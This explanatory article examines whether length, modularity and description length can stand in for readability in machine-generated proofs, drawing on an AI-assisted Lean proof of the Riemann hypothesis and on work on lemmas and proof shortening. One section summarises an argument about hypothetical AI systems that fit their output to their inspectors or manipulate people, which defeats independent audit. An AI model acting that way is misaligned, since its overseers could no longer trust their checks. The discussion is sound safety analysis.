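# Brevity, modularity and description length as stand-ins for the readability of machine output

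## What is a structural proxy for readability, and why use one?

Machines now write proofs, programs and equations that machines can check but people struggle to follow. A structural proxy for readability is a score, such as length, that a program computes from the output alone. Researchers use these scores for mathematical proofs, software and the formulas that scientists fit to data, instead of asking whether anyone understands the output. Whether output with a better score is easier to understand is an open question in all three areas.

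The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the largest example so far. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was the best-known open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted entirely of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. That is likely more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge did not publish the prose version, which runs to about 60,000 pages according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

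In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified within a day that the proof of the hypothesis is correct, but left the explanation of its ideas to later work. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true."

Volunteers first tried to shrink the code by using software to find everything that the final theorems never use and deleting it, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. This saved about 8% at most, so very little of the code was dead, and the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the whole, and the rest built the tools for it.

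Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite of the proof, made with colleagues and Claude. Sernau briefly describes the method as unrolling the definitions until the proof is one long flat derivation, looking for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and then rolling it all up again. Some parts also needed new arguments. The rewrite has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000, with a reading guide. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original.

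So the edition meant for readers is about four times as long as the shortest one, even though both figures exclude comments. (With comments and blank lines, the totals are 477,000 and 113,000.) Cutting the proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 may well have made it more readable, but the people who made the two editions evidently thought that cutting it further would make it harder to read. By Jay's account, no mathematician had yet read the proof through, so it was unclear whether the readable edition was in fact readable.

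Ordinary prose has not made the proof readable either. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted a guide to the original proof with the help of several AI systems. The draft of 22 November has 265 pages, a hundred more than the previous day's, and covers only the simplest case, the Riemann zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two supporting estimates. The estimates follow from theorems in the literature, but the main inequality does not. Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proves none of them outright, so a reader who wants to know why the inequality holds must still read the Lean code.

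Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, calls the missing work proof digestion and wants mathematicians to value it more. Digestion ends when a result has its "right proof rather than its first proof". A structural proxy is a property that a machine can measure, meant to let the machine do some of this work.

### Formal proofs in miniature

A formal proof is a proof written so that a computer can check every step. People and machines write formal proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, whose main shared library of mathematics is Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) that Mathlib contains a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, though no one has proved it. Here are two very small theorems in Lean.

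```lean
theorem twice (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by
  omega

theorem four_times (n : Nat) : (n + n) + (n + n) = 2 * (2 * n) := by
  rw [twice n, twice (2 * n)]
```

Each theorem has a name, then a statement about any natural number `n`, then a proof after the word `by`. The proofs are made of tactics, which are commands that tell Lean how to build the next part of the proof. The tactic `omega` proves simple whole-number arithmetic by itself. The tactic `rw` rewrites the statement using a known equation. In the second proof, `rw` first turns each `n + n` into `2 * n`, which leaves `2 * n + 2 * n = 2 * (2 * n)`. It then applies the same equation again, with `2 * n` in place of `n`, and the two sides match.

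The first theorem serves as a lemma here: an intermediate statement that one proves once and then uses, in this case twice. (Logicians call the corresponding rule of inference the cut.)

Lean does not take the tactics on trust. It builds from them a proof term, the full derivation, which for the second theorem amounts to this:

```lean
Eq.trans (congrArg (fun x => x + x) (twice n)) (twice (2 * n))
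```

The proof replaces `n + n` with `2 * n` on both sides of the plus sign, then chains this step with the second use of the lemma. The term that Lean actually builds from `rw` is bulkier because it records each change to the statement. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks the term. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends also running several independently written checkers in case one of them has a bug.

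Even this example shows problems with scoring readability by length. A call to `omega` alone would also prove the second theorem. That proof is shorter and needs no lemma, but it hides the main idea, that doubling a number twice multiplies it by four. The length also depends on whether we count the tactics or the term they produce.

### Brevity, modularity and description length

Brevity scores are the simplest kind. A program counts lines, characters, tactics, or the symbols in the proof term, and a lower count is better. The argument for brevity is that every step takes some attention to read, so removing one should save some. But writers often add steps to help the reader.

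Modularity is how well the output divides into parts and reuses them. One might measure it by counting how often later proofs use each lemma, or by how long the chains of dependence are. The choice of measure matters because only some ways of dividing the output leave parts that a person can understand one at a time. By number of files, the original Riemann proof is highly modular, with 175,187 files and a longest chain of imports of 203. Yet Sernau had to flatten this structure to find the simplifications that the file boundaries concealed.

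Description length is the number of bits or symbols that it takes to write something down in a fixed language, and the choice of language affects the count. The best-known rule built on it is minimum description length, or MDL. It tells a modeller with data *D* to choose the hypothesis *H* that makes this sum smallest:

**L(H) + L(D given H)**

The first part of the description length is the length of the hypothesis. The second is the length of the data when encoded using the hypothesis. If the hypothesis gives the data a probability *P*, the second part is about −log₂ *P* bits, so data that are less probable under the hypothesis take more bits to encode.

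In an invented example with twenty measurements, each coefficient in a formula takes 10 bits. A constant has one coefficient but fits badly, and correcting its errors takes 8 bits per measurement, for a total of 10 + 160 = 170 bits. A straight line has two coefficients and needs only 5 bits of correction per measurement, for a total of 20 + 100 = 120 bits. A curve with twenty coefficients can pass through every point and needs no correction, but its coefficients take 200 bits. The line has the shortest total description, although the constant is the shortest formula and the curve is the most accurate.

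The same sum applies to proofs and programs. Let *H* be a library of lemmas or functions, and let *D* be a collection of proofs or programs rewritten to use the library. Adding a lemma then shortens the total description only if its uses save more bits than its statement and proof take up. Description length therefore reflects modularity as well as brevity, because it falls when parts are reused and rises when the library includes parts that nothing else needs. Whether the parts that save bits also make sense to a person is an empirical question.

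### Why leave the reader out?

The most obvious reason to use a structural proxy, rather than ask readers or train a model to predict what they will say, is that it takes less time and effort. A program can count the lines of a proof in seconds and gives the same answer every time. A reader who spent only ten seconds on each line of the compact Riemann proof would need more than 200 hours, and few people have the background to try. An AI system that learns by trial and error may need scores for huge numbers of drafts.

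The other reason is safety. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for caution about advanced AI systems that contain models of people, such as a learned model of what people approve of. Their main worry is the loss of an independent audit. They imagine a system that designs a city's transit network and whose designs look good to the people who inspect them. If the system has no model of people, looking good is decent evidence of being good. If it has a model of what people approve of, it may have fitted its designs to the inspectors, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. They compare this with a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the less we can learn from it about what the student knows.

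They also worry that a system that goes wrong because of a bug is more dangerous if it contains a lot of knowledge about people, because the knowledge that helps it predict people also helps it manipulate them. A system that only solves puzzles has much less of this knowledge to misuse.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss readability, though they name theorem proving as a task that might need no model of people. The audit argument also applies to readability. A prover rewarded for proofs that readers call clear may learn what gives readers a feeling of clarity. The readers' verdict then stops being a check on the proof, because the prover has been trained to obtain it. If the prover is rewarded for short proofs with reusable lemmas instead, the readers' verdict remains separate evidence.

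Their reservations also apply here, and one is more serious than in their examples. They write that explicit specifications are fragile because people usually leave out something they care about. A structural proxy is an explicit specification, and it leaves out the reader. The transit planner's goal of moving people about can be partly described without describing what inspectors like. No part of readability can be described independently of the reader, because whether a proof is readable depends on who is reading it.

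They also concede that seemingly neutral tasks leak information about the people who set them, and that a system trained on human-written text is much more likely to form models of people than one trained in an artificial environment. This considerably weakens the safety case for current systems. Claude, which wrote all the code and documentation of the two shorter Riemann editions, was trained on vast amounts of human writing. Scoring its proofs by length would at most avoid rewarding it for using its knowledge of people on its readers, and would leave that knowledge in place.

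The independence is also easier to lose than it looks. Suppose a designer tries ten structural scores and keeps the one whose proofs look clearest. Human approval has then shaped the system through the designer's choice. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this kind of leak and think it weaker than training directly on approval, because the selection happens less often. That seems right, but a structural score still gives only a degree of independence, with no guarantee. A strict ban on modelling people would also rule out some useful oversight, because people who oversee how a system reasons will teach it something about themselves as they correct it. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive, and for readability the stronger argument is the practical one that structural scores are easy to compute.

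### How to tell whether a proxy works

A proxy is only as good as its agreement with comprehension, meaning what a reader can do after reading. The strongest evidence of comprehension comes from tests that a reader can fail. An experimenter might ask the reader what an assumption is for, or whether the same method works on a new problem. Another good test is to plant a mistake in the proof or program and see who finds it. Having readers write summaries is useful for long arguments, where detailed questions can miss the overall idea, though someone has to grade the summaries.

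Reading time is strong evidence of readability only alongside other measures, such as answers to questions about the text. A reader may finish quickly because the text is clear or because they gave up. If they also answer correctly, the text was probably clear. Readers' backgrounds matter too, since a proof that suits a number theorist may be too hard for a student who could have followed a longer one.

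Ratings and preferences are weaker measures of readability. They are easy to collect and can show whether people would choose to read on. But people can feel that they have understood an argument and then fail to use it, and a familiar style or a tidy layout can raise a rating without improving readers' answers to questions about the text. A system trained to please people would also learn to satisfy these measures first.

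By these standards, the Riemann editions provide almost no evidence about readability. The label "readable" is the makers' own judgement, so it counts as a rating. Rubinstein's draft guide is closer to a real test because it is an attempt at a summary, and readers can see that it stops at thirteen hypotheses still without a proof. But Rubinstein worked from the original 17 million lines with AI assistance, so we can't tell from the draft which of the two shorter editions a mathematician would learn more from.

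## How much do lemmas shorten a proof, and what does a shortest proof look like?

Logicians can prove how much longer some proofs become without lemmas. In extreme cases the longer version would not fit in the universe, so people cannot do without lemmas. But the shortest proof of a theorem is not necessarily the easiest to read, and people who search for very short proofs often find ones that are hard to follow.

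### The cut rule and the doubling example

The cut rule is the formal version of using a lemma. Suppose that some assumptions Γ are enough to prove a statement A, and that Γ and A together are enough to prove a goal C. Then Γ alone is enough to prove C. With ⊢ for "proves", logicians write the rule like this:

```
Γ ⊢ A        Γ, A ⊢ C
---------------------
        Γ ⊢ C
```

The lemma A disappears below the line, and it can be any statement at all.

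In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that first-order logic, the logic of "for every object" and "there is an object", never needs this rule, because a mechanical procedure turns any proof with cuts into a proof of the same theorem without them. *The Logic Notes*, a set of university teaching notes, removes the cuts one at a time, always choosing one with no other cut above it. In effect, the procedure replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof, adapted to the particular case needed there.

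A cut-free proof contains only material that already appears in the theorem. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (Hetzl, Leitsch and colleagues, 2014) explains that this makes the search much smaller, because the machine never has to guess a lemma. Automated provers therefore typically produce cut-free proofs. The same paper gives a standard example of the drawback.

Assume P(a), and that P(x) implies P(f(x)) for every x. The goal is to prove P of f applied 2ⁿ times to a, which is 1,024 times for n = 10. Without lemmas, we must apply the rule to a, then to f(a), then to f(f(a)), and so on, 1,024 times in all. A proof can't skip any of these cases. If it skipped the one that leads from 500 applications of f to 501, we could let P be true up to 500 applications and false after that. Every case the proof used would then hold, but the goal would be false.

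Lemmas make the proof much shorter:

| Lemma | Statement, for every x | How to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(x) implies P(f²(x)) | use the rule twice |
| 2 | P(x) implies P(f⁴(x)) | use lemma 1 twice |
| 3 | P(x) implies P(f⁸(x)) | use lemma 2 twice |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | P(x) implies P(f¹⁰²⁴(x)) | use lemma 9 twice |

That makes twenty uses, plus one more to apply lemma 10 to a. Hetzl and colleagues compare the two proofs to writing a number in tally marks and in binary.

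The lemmas shorten the proof more when we count symbols than when we count steps. Written out in full, the 1,024 cases of the long proof contain 1,048,576 copies of f. The short proof contains several thousand, including 1,024 in the goal alone. The lemmas therefore cut the number of symbols more than a hundredfold and the number of steps about fiftyfold.

But no reader would work through all 1,024 lines. After three or four they would see the pattern and say "and so on", so the length of the long proof greatly overstates its difficulty. (The phrase "and so on" is itself a kind of lemma, and one that the cut-free proof has no means of stating.)

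### Towers of exponentials

The doubling lemmas all have a simple form, "for every x" followed by a plain implication. Lemmas that mix "for every" with "there is" can save far more. The logicians Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found theorems that show how much, and Hetzl and colleagues, in *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (2014), summarise the result. Some theorems have a proof of length n with cuts, but only proofs of length 2ₙ without them, where

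**2₀ = 1 and 2ₙ₊₁ = 2 to the power 2ₙ**

The values begin 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next has 19,729 digits. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, showed that the height of this tower can come within a constant of the depth of the formulas in the original proof, where depth is the number of layers of logical structure in a formula.

Statman and Orevkov built their theorems to be bad cases, so we can't infer from them how much ordinary mathematics grows when someone expands its lemmas. That has to be measured. The result also suggests that a step count leaves out some of the reader's work, because the lemmas that save the most steps have the most complicated logical form, and a reader has to understand a lemma before using it.

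### What a stronger logic can save

Gentzen's theorem compares proofs with and without lemmas in the same logic, but moving to a stronger logic can also shorten a proof. Second-order logic can make statements about all sets or properties of objects, as well as about the objects themselves, and higher-order logics extend this to sets of sets, properties of properties, and so on. According to Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Kurt Gödel first noted this speed-up in 1936. His theorem concerns systems of arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length k in the stronger system, while their shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than f(k). These need not be theorems that anyone wants to read about.

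The philosopher George Boolos, who had already defended lemmas in *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), supplied a concrete case in a 1987 article, "A Curious Inference". Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set out its five premises, in which s(x) stands for the next number after x:

```
f(x, 1) = s(1)
f(1, s(y)) = s(s(f(1, y)))
f(s(x), s(y)) = f(x, f(s(x), y))
D(1)
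D(x) implies D(s(x))
```

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), with 5 short for s(s(s(s(1)))). The last two premises are the same as in the doubling example, so we can get from D(1) to the conclusion one number at a time, and the length of that proof depends on how large f(5, 5) is. On the ordinary numbers, f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos, so f(3, 4) is already 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. A cut-free first-order proof needs a number of steps comparable to f(5, 5). Even with lemmas, first-order proofs remain too long to write out, and Ketland describes the shortest derivation in a standard first-order system as astronomically huge.

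The second-order proof takes a page or two. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. Call x good if the values of y for which f(x, y) is in N form an inductive set. The first two premises show that 1 is good. The first and third show that if x is good, so is s(x). Applying this four times shows that 5 is good, so f(5, 5) is in N. Since the things with property D form an inductive set, f(5, 5) has property D.

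Benzmüller and colleagues found that automated higher-order provers could not solve the problem unaided, but discovered the necessary lemmas themselves when given two definitions by hand, one of "inductive" and one for when f(x, y) is in N. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) reports that the definition of "inductive" is now enough, and that the provers then finish in milliseconds.

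Boolos's example is more relevant to readers than Gödel's theorem, because people do accept the inference. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, argues that the reasoning that convinces them cannot be first-order, since any reasonable first-order version is far too long: "Perhaps God does not need cut. We do." The logician Harvey Friedman, to whom Heck was replying, objects that we can treat the inference as mathematics instead of pure logic, add axioms about sets, and stay within first-order logic. Either way the reader needs the idea of an inductive set, so the dispute matters less for readability than for the philosophy of logic. But the example compares a one-page proof with one too long for anyone to write down, so it doesn't help us choose between a proof of 50 steps and one of 60.

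### Hilbert's cancelled problem

David Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems had 23 entries in its published form. The historian Rüdiger Thiele later found a 24th in one of Hilbert's notebooks, which *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2003) dates to about 1901. In it Hilbert asks for criteria of simplicity for proofs, or for a way to prove that a given proof is the simplest possible, and supposes that under given conditions there can be only one simplest proof. He also proposes a structural proxy for simplicity. Each step of a calculation applies some law, such as the commutative law of addition, so one can count the applications to decide which proof of, say, Pythagoras's theorem is simplest.

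Nobody knows why Hilbert dropped the problem. In *What is Hilbert's 24th Problem?*, Kahle and Oitavem (2018) read the whole note as more about mathematical concepts than logical bookkeeping, and doubt that length is a good measure of simplicity. Elisha Loomis collected more than 350 proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, and Kahle and Oitavem think it very doubtful that anyone would want to call the shortest the simplest. They add that it is often easy to say which of two proofs is simpler, but that such judgements have not so far led to general criteria.

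People who work with automated provers adopted length anyway. Larry Wos, a pioneer of the field, spent years looking for short proofs with a program called OTTER. One target was a formula that the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz had published in the 1930s without a proof:

```
((x → y) → (((¬z → ¬u) → v) → z)) → (w → ((z → x) → (u → x)))
```

Here → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Łukasiewicz noted that this one axiom, which has 23 symbols not counting brackets, is enough for all of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". OTTER found a 200-step proof. Wos (2002), in *A Spectrum of Applications of Automated Reasoning*, remarks that few people would enjoy examining it closely. More than a year of intermittent work shortened it to 50 steps, and Wos left finding a shorter proof as a challenge.

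One of Wos's methods, called cramming, shortens the proof of a theorem with several parts by looking for proofs of the parts that share as many steps as possible. In one case it replaced a 10-step proof of one part with a 35-step proof, which made the whole proof shorter because the 35-step proof reused steps needed elsewhere. Minimizing the total length can therefore make the proof worse for a reader interested in only one part.

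Wos also counted other changes as simplifications, including using fewer variables and shorter formulas. Avoiding "big" lemmas was another, because the reader then doesn't have to master their proofs. In the doubling example, though, removing the lemmas lengthens the proof from twenty steps to a thousand. Wos accepted that improving a proof on one measure may make it worse on another.

Kinyon (2018), in *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving*, follows one such trade-off in detail. Kinyon, a mathematician who uses provers in algebra, writes that the first proof a prover finds is never simple. His remedy is to give the steps of the first proof back to the prover as hints and run it again, which sends the search off in a different direction. He also lowers the permitted weight of a step, meaning the number of symbols in it. For a theorem about loops, which are like groups without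 the associative law, the results were these:

| Run | Steps | Longest chain of steps | Heaviest formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | 470 | 43 | 87 |
| With hints | 265 | 42 | 49 |
| New hints | 236 | 39 | 49 |
| Weight at most 48 | 192 | 33 | 41 |
| Weight at most 40 | 216 | 35 | 39 |
| Weight at most 33 | 195 | 29 | 34 |
| Best found | 150 | 29 | 34 |

The heaviest formula stays at 34 in the last two rows because two of the assumptions have that weight. The 195-step proof has noticeably smaller formulas than the 192-step proof, and Kinyon asks whether the longer proof should count as simpler but leaves the question open. The step count also omits rewrites, the routine substitutions made by Prover9, the program he used, so a proof with fewer steps may have more uncounted work in each step.

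### Ten steps that are hard to follow

Even a very short proof can be opaque. In 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to work out which algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern a single operation ◇ about which nothing else is known. One proof, by the automated prover Vampire, took 62 steps and was so unintelligible that Tao challenged people to find another by any means. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule (2026), in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)*, cut it to 20 steps with a tool called Krympa. On another problem from the project, Krympa cut a proof from 151 steps to 10. The 10-step proof below, with abbreviations added, derives x◇x = (y◇(z◇x))◇x from one axiom.

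```
Axiom     x = y◇((z◇x)◇(y◇x))

Lemma 1   (x◇y)◇(z◇y) = w◇(y◇(w◇((x◇y)◇(z◇y))))
Lemma 2   (x◇y)◇(z◇y) = z◇(y◇y)
Lemma 3   y = x◇(x◇(y◇y))

Write s for x◇x, and u for y◇(z◇x).

s = u◇(u◇(s◇s))                      by lemma 3
  = u◇(u◇(z◇(z◇((s◇s)◇(s◇s)))))      by lemma 3
  = u◇(u◇(z◇(z◇(s◇(s◇s)))))          by lemma 2
  = u◇(u◇(z◇(z◇x)))                  by lemma 3
  = u◇(z◇((z◇x)◇(z◇x)))              by lemma 2
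  = u◇(z◇(z◇s))                      by lemma 2
  = u◇x                              by lemma 3
```

Each lemma takes one step and the final chain takes seven. Anyone can check a line in a minute or so by matching it against the lemma, but it is hard to see why anyone would write that line. The first line introduces u, which has no visible connection with s, and the second introduces z in the same way. Lemma 3 would allow any expression in those places, and the reader learns only at the end why these were the right ones. Without the abbreviations, the expression grows from two letters to sixteen before it shrinks to four. The symbol ◇ also has no meaning that could guide the reader.

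The chain's third and fourth equalities also show that (s◇s)◇(s◇s) = x. Every element is therefore the square of something, a useful fact that the proof leaves implicit. Lemma 3 then gives z◇(z◇x) = s◇s for every z. If we make these two facts lemmas, the mysterious opening becomes a plain substitution of one known expression for another. The proof then has twelve steps instead of ten, so a program that minimises steps would reject it. This version is probably easier to follow, although nobody has tested it on readers.

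The most thorough study of a proof like this is by Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica. In 2000 Wolfram discovered that a single axiom is enough for Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Wolfram, in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, writes it as

**((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r**

where the dot can stand for "not both". The machine proof has 307 steps. According to Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025), nobody has made much headway in understanding it in a quarter of a century. Much of the work goes into proving that p·q = q·p, which takes 104 steps with lemmas and 83,314 without them. The lemmas shorten this part by a factor of 800, and Wolfram still finds the 104 steps incomprehensible.

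Wolfram then looked for better building blocks by having the prover derive 1,341 theorems from the axiom, and found 49 lemmas that occurred in every proof. These lemmas score well on any count of reuse, but they tend to be long and correspond to nothing familiar. When the prover could assume all 49, the proof that p·q = q·p shrank to 51 lemmas but did not seem any easier to understand. For another theorem, assuming p·q = q·p and one further lemma cut the proof from 56 steps to 9, and Wolfram found even those nine remarkably hard to follow.

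These are one reader's impressions, not results of a comprehension test. Wolfram suspects the theorem has no explanation a person could grasp. He may be right, but Boolos's inference is a reason for caution, because it also looks hopeless until someone thinks of inductive sets.

Mathematicians do sometimes learn from long machine proofs. *Commutativity theorems for groups and semigroups* (2017) describes how mathematicians set out to turn a 167-step machine proof into a human one. Some of its length was accidental. Changing how the prover ordered expressions removed 19 steps, and at one point a person could see that the proof was essentially finished. The prover had no way to express a more general theorem that covers every exponent. For that theorem, the mathematicians found the pattern in special cases and formulated a lemma that contained the essential idea. Comparing several cases helped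 them here, and no score computed from a single proof would reward that.

### Why searches rarely reach the minimum

None of these searches establishes that its best proof is the shortest. One theoretical obstacle is that first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Hetzl and colleagues point out that if we could compute from a statement a limit on how many special cases of its assumptions a cut-free proof could need, we could try every combination up to that limit and find out whether the statement has a proof. So no such limit is computable, and we cannot generally tell in advance how long even the shortest cut-free proof will be.

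Once we have a proof of 50 steps, we can find the shortest by checking the finite number of proofs with fewer steps, but that number is usually enormous. Wolfram counted the results that follow from his axiom by the more general of the prover's two kinds of step, and found 24 after one round and 31,431 after the next. The proof that p·q = q·p uses 4 of the 24 and 13 of the 31,431. Exhaustive search is therefore feasible only for very short proofs, and even then provers often miss the shortest one. Among 5,062 results that Wolfram knew to have two-step proofs, the prover most often used four steps.

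Practical tools rely on heuristics instead. Krympa uses Vampire and a second prover, Twee, to prove each intermediate result of a Vampire proof afresh, with a limit of ten seconds per attempt, and then joins the shortest pieces. On 117 problems whose original proofs had at least 15 steps, the average fell from 26.3 steps to 11.4. But when Kondylidou and colleagues added another way of posing each problem, the average was slightly worse, at 11.8. An exact minimiser could never do worse with more options. The extra attempts changed which pieces Krympa joined, and a prover that succeeds after 9.98 seconds on one run may time out on the next.

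## Can a program find the lemmas that a machine proof lacks?

Automated provers usually leave lemmas out of their proofs, but a program can sometimes put them back. Hetzl and colleagues do this with a method called cut introduction, which looks for repetition. When a proof uses an assumption many times in a regular pattern, the repeated reasoning can be done once, in a lemma. They explain that the more obvious method, running Gentzen's procedure for removing lemmas in reverse, fails in practice because the procedure sometimes deletes part of a proof. Anyone running it backwards would have to guess whole passages that left no trace.

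### From repeated steps to a lemma

Take the doubling example with 16 in place of 1,024, so that the goal is P(f¹⁶(a)). The program starts by listing what the cut-free proof substitutes for x each time it uses the rule that P(x) implies P(f(x)):

```
a, f(a), f²(a), f³(a), …, f¹⁵(a)
```

This list holds nearly everything that matters about the proof because of a theorem by the logician Jacques Herbrand. If a goal follows from general assumptions in first-order logic, it also follows from finitely many particular cases of those assumptions by propositional logic alone. According to *Extraction of Expansion Trees*, people who analyse proofs often need these cases more than the full formal proof, which may be too large to interpret.

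Next, the program looks for a small grammar that generates the list. A grammar here is a set of templates and a set of terms to fill them with:

```
templates   x    f(x)    f²(x)    f³(x)
fillers     a    f⁴(a)   f⁸(a)    f¹²(a)
```

Putting every filler into every template gives all 16 terms. For example, f¹⁰(a) is the template f²(x) filled with f⁸(a). To find the grammar, the program takes groups of terms from the list and works out the most specific template that fits each group. The group f²(a), f⁶(a), f¹⁰(a), f¹⁴(a) gives the template f²(x), with the fillers above. The program then combines groups that have the same fillers until they cover the whole list.

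The grammar shows where to use the rule and where to use the lemma, but it leaves open what the lemma is. One choice always works, which is to take the rule's four cases, one for each template, and join them with "and":

```
    P(x)     → P(f(x))
and P(f(x))  → P(f²(x))
and P(f²(x)) → P(f³(x))
and P(f³(x)) → P(f⁴(x))
```

This lemma is clumsy, so the program simplifies it. It replaces two of the lines with a single line that follows from them, then checks that the weaker lemma is still enough to prove the goal. The first two lines become P(x) → P(f²(x)), and two more replacements leave P(x) → P(f⁴(x)).

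Finally, the program rebuilds the proof. It proves the lemma by using the rule at x, f(x), f²(x) and f³(x). It then gets from P(a) to P(f¹⁶(a)) by using the lemma at a, f⁴(a), f⁸(a) and f¹²(a). The new proof uses the rule four times and the lemma four times, for a total of eight uses instead of 16.

In other small examples, the program found lemmas that a person might well choose. One example assumes that f(0) = 0 and f(s(x)) = f(x) + 1, where s(x) is the next number after x, and the goal is to prove f(4) = 4. The program found the lemma "if f(x) = x, then f(s(x)) = s(x)", which is the usual induction step for proving f(x) = x. The new proof had 45% as many steps as the old one. But a different cut-free proof of the same theorem led to the lemma f(s(x)) = s(f(x)), which is hardly more than the second assumption in another notation. The lemma therefore depends on the starting proof as well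 as the theorem.

### How much one lemma can save

A grammar with m templates and n fillers generates at most m × n terms, and the new proof has m + n uses. Eight uses can therefore replace at most 4 × 4 = 16, and an uneven split such as 2 + 6 replaces only 12. In general, one lemma cannot reduce N uses to fewer than 2√N. Logicians call this quadratic compression, because the old number is at most proportional to the square of the new one. One lemma can therefore reduce the 1,024 uses in the original example to 32 + 32 = 64 at best.

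Several lemmas can do better than one because they split the number of uses into more factors. The doubling lemmas reduce 1,024 uses to about 20 this way. This compression is exponential, which is the most that lemmas of the form "for every x" can achieve, according to *The problem of Π2-cut-introduction* (Leitsch and Lettmann, 2016). With 16 uses, the extra lemmas gain nothing, because 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 is eight, the same total as with one lemma.

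Lemmas that mix "for every" with "there is" can save more. In Leitsch and Lettmann's example, we can read P(x, y) as "a path leads from x to y". One assumption is that from every point x a path leads to at least one of the points f₁(x), …, fₙ(x), but we don't know which. Another is that if a path leads to y, then one also leads to f(y). To reach the goal we have to follow n − 1 paths in a row. Without a lemma, the proof has to allow for every choice at every stage, which takes more than nⁿ instances. The lemma "for every x there is a y such that a path leads from x to f(y)" reduces this to 4n + 3. For n = 10, that is 43 instances instead of more than ten billion. The lemma is also easy to explain, since it means that there is always a way onward and it doesn't matter which.

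Mixed lemmas are much harder to find than "for every" lemmas. Every grammar for the simpler kind yields a lemma, but Leitsch and Lettmann found a grammar for the mixed kind that yields none. They leave open whether a program can always tell if a suitable lemma exists. People also had to work out the grammars for their prototype by hand, so the large experiments have used only "for every" lemmas.

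### Results on thousands of proofs

The TSTP library is a public collection of proofs found by automated provers. Hetzl and colleagues tried to add a single lemma to each of the library's proofs from the prover Prover9. *On the Generation of Quantified Lemmas* (Ebner, Hetzl and colleagues, 2018) later tested several versions of the method on proofs from many provers.

| Number of proofs | Hetzl and colleagues | Ebner and colleagues |
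|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 6,341 | 138,005 |
| Program could import | 5,254 | 68,198 |
| Use some assumption more than once | 2,849 | 35,480 |
| Program found a useful lemma | 548 | 12,035 |

Most of the proofs in the larger experiment were excluded before the search for lemmas began. About half were in formats the program could not handle or left out details it needed. Nearly half of the rest used each assumption at most once, which leaves no repetition for a lemma to remove. The program found lemmas for 34% of the remainder, with a limit of one minute per attempt.

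In the earlier experiment, the program succeeded on 19% of the proofs. For another 49%, it showed that no single lemma of this kind would reduce the number of instances. That result applies only to the particular proof, since another proof of the same theorem may contain more repetition.

The later program was most successful when the list had between 10 and 50 terms, and it often found a grammar half the size of the list. Yet when Ebner and colleagues counted every step, the finished proofs were typically about 1.5 times as long as cut-free ones. They made the cut-free proofs for this comparison themselves, because the provers' original proofs use different rules of inference. Counting instances leaves out the propositional steps that connect them, and stating and applying a lemma probably adds some of these steps. The version with lemmas would therefore suit a reader who wants fewer cases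 to consider, but not one who wants fewer lines.

### Inventing definitions and mining libraries

Another way to compress a proof is to invent definitions. Ebner and colleagues mention a 2010 method by Vyskočil, Stanovský and Urban that does this for long terms. In the ten-step proof by Krympa, for example, u abbreviates y◇(z◇x) and occurs 11 times in the final chain. The full term has five symbols, not counting brackets, so u saves 44 symbols and takes seven to define, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

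A program can also search a whole library for new lemmas, rather than one proof at a time. Kaliszyk and Urban (2015), in *Learning-assisted theorem proving with millions of lemmas*, did this with the proof assistant HOL Light and with Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres. The recorded inferences in the core of HOL Light alone supplied about 200,000 candidate lemmas. When Kaliszyk and Urban translated these for automated provers, about a third of the resulting clauses were already covered by other clauses. They then scored the candidates to select good lemmas, mostly with simple measures, because more complex measures of how interesting a lemma is could not yet handle so much data.

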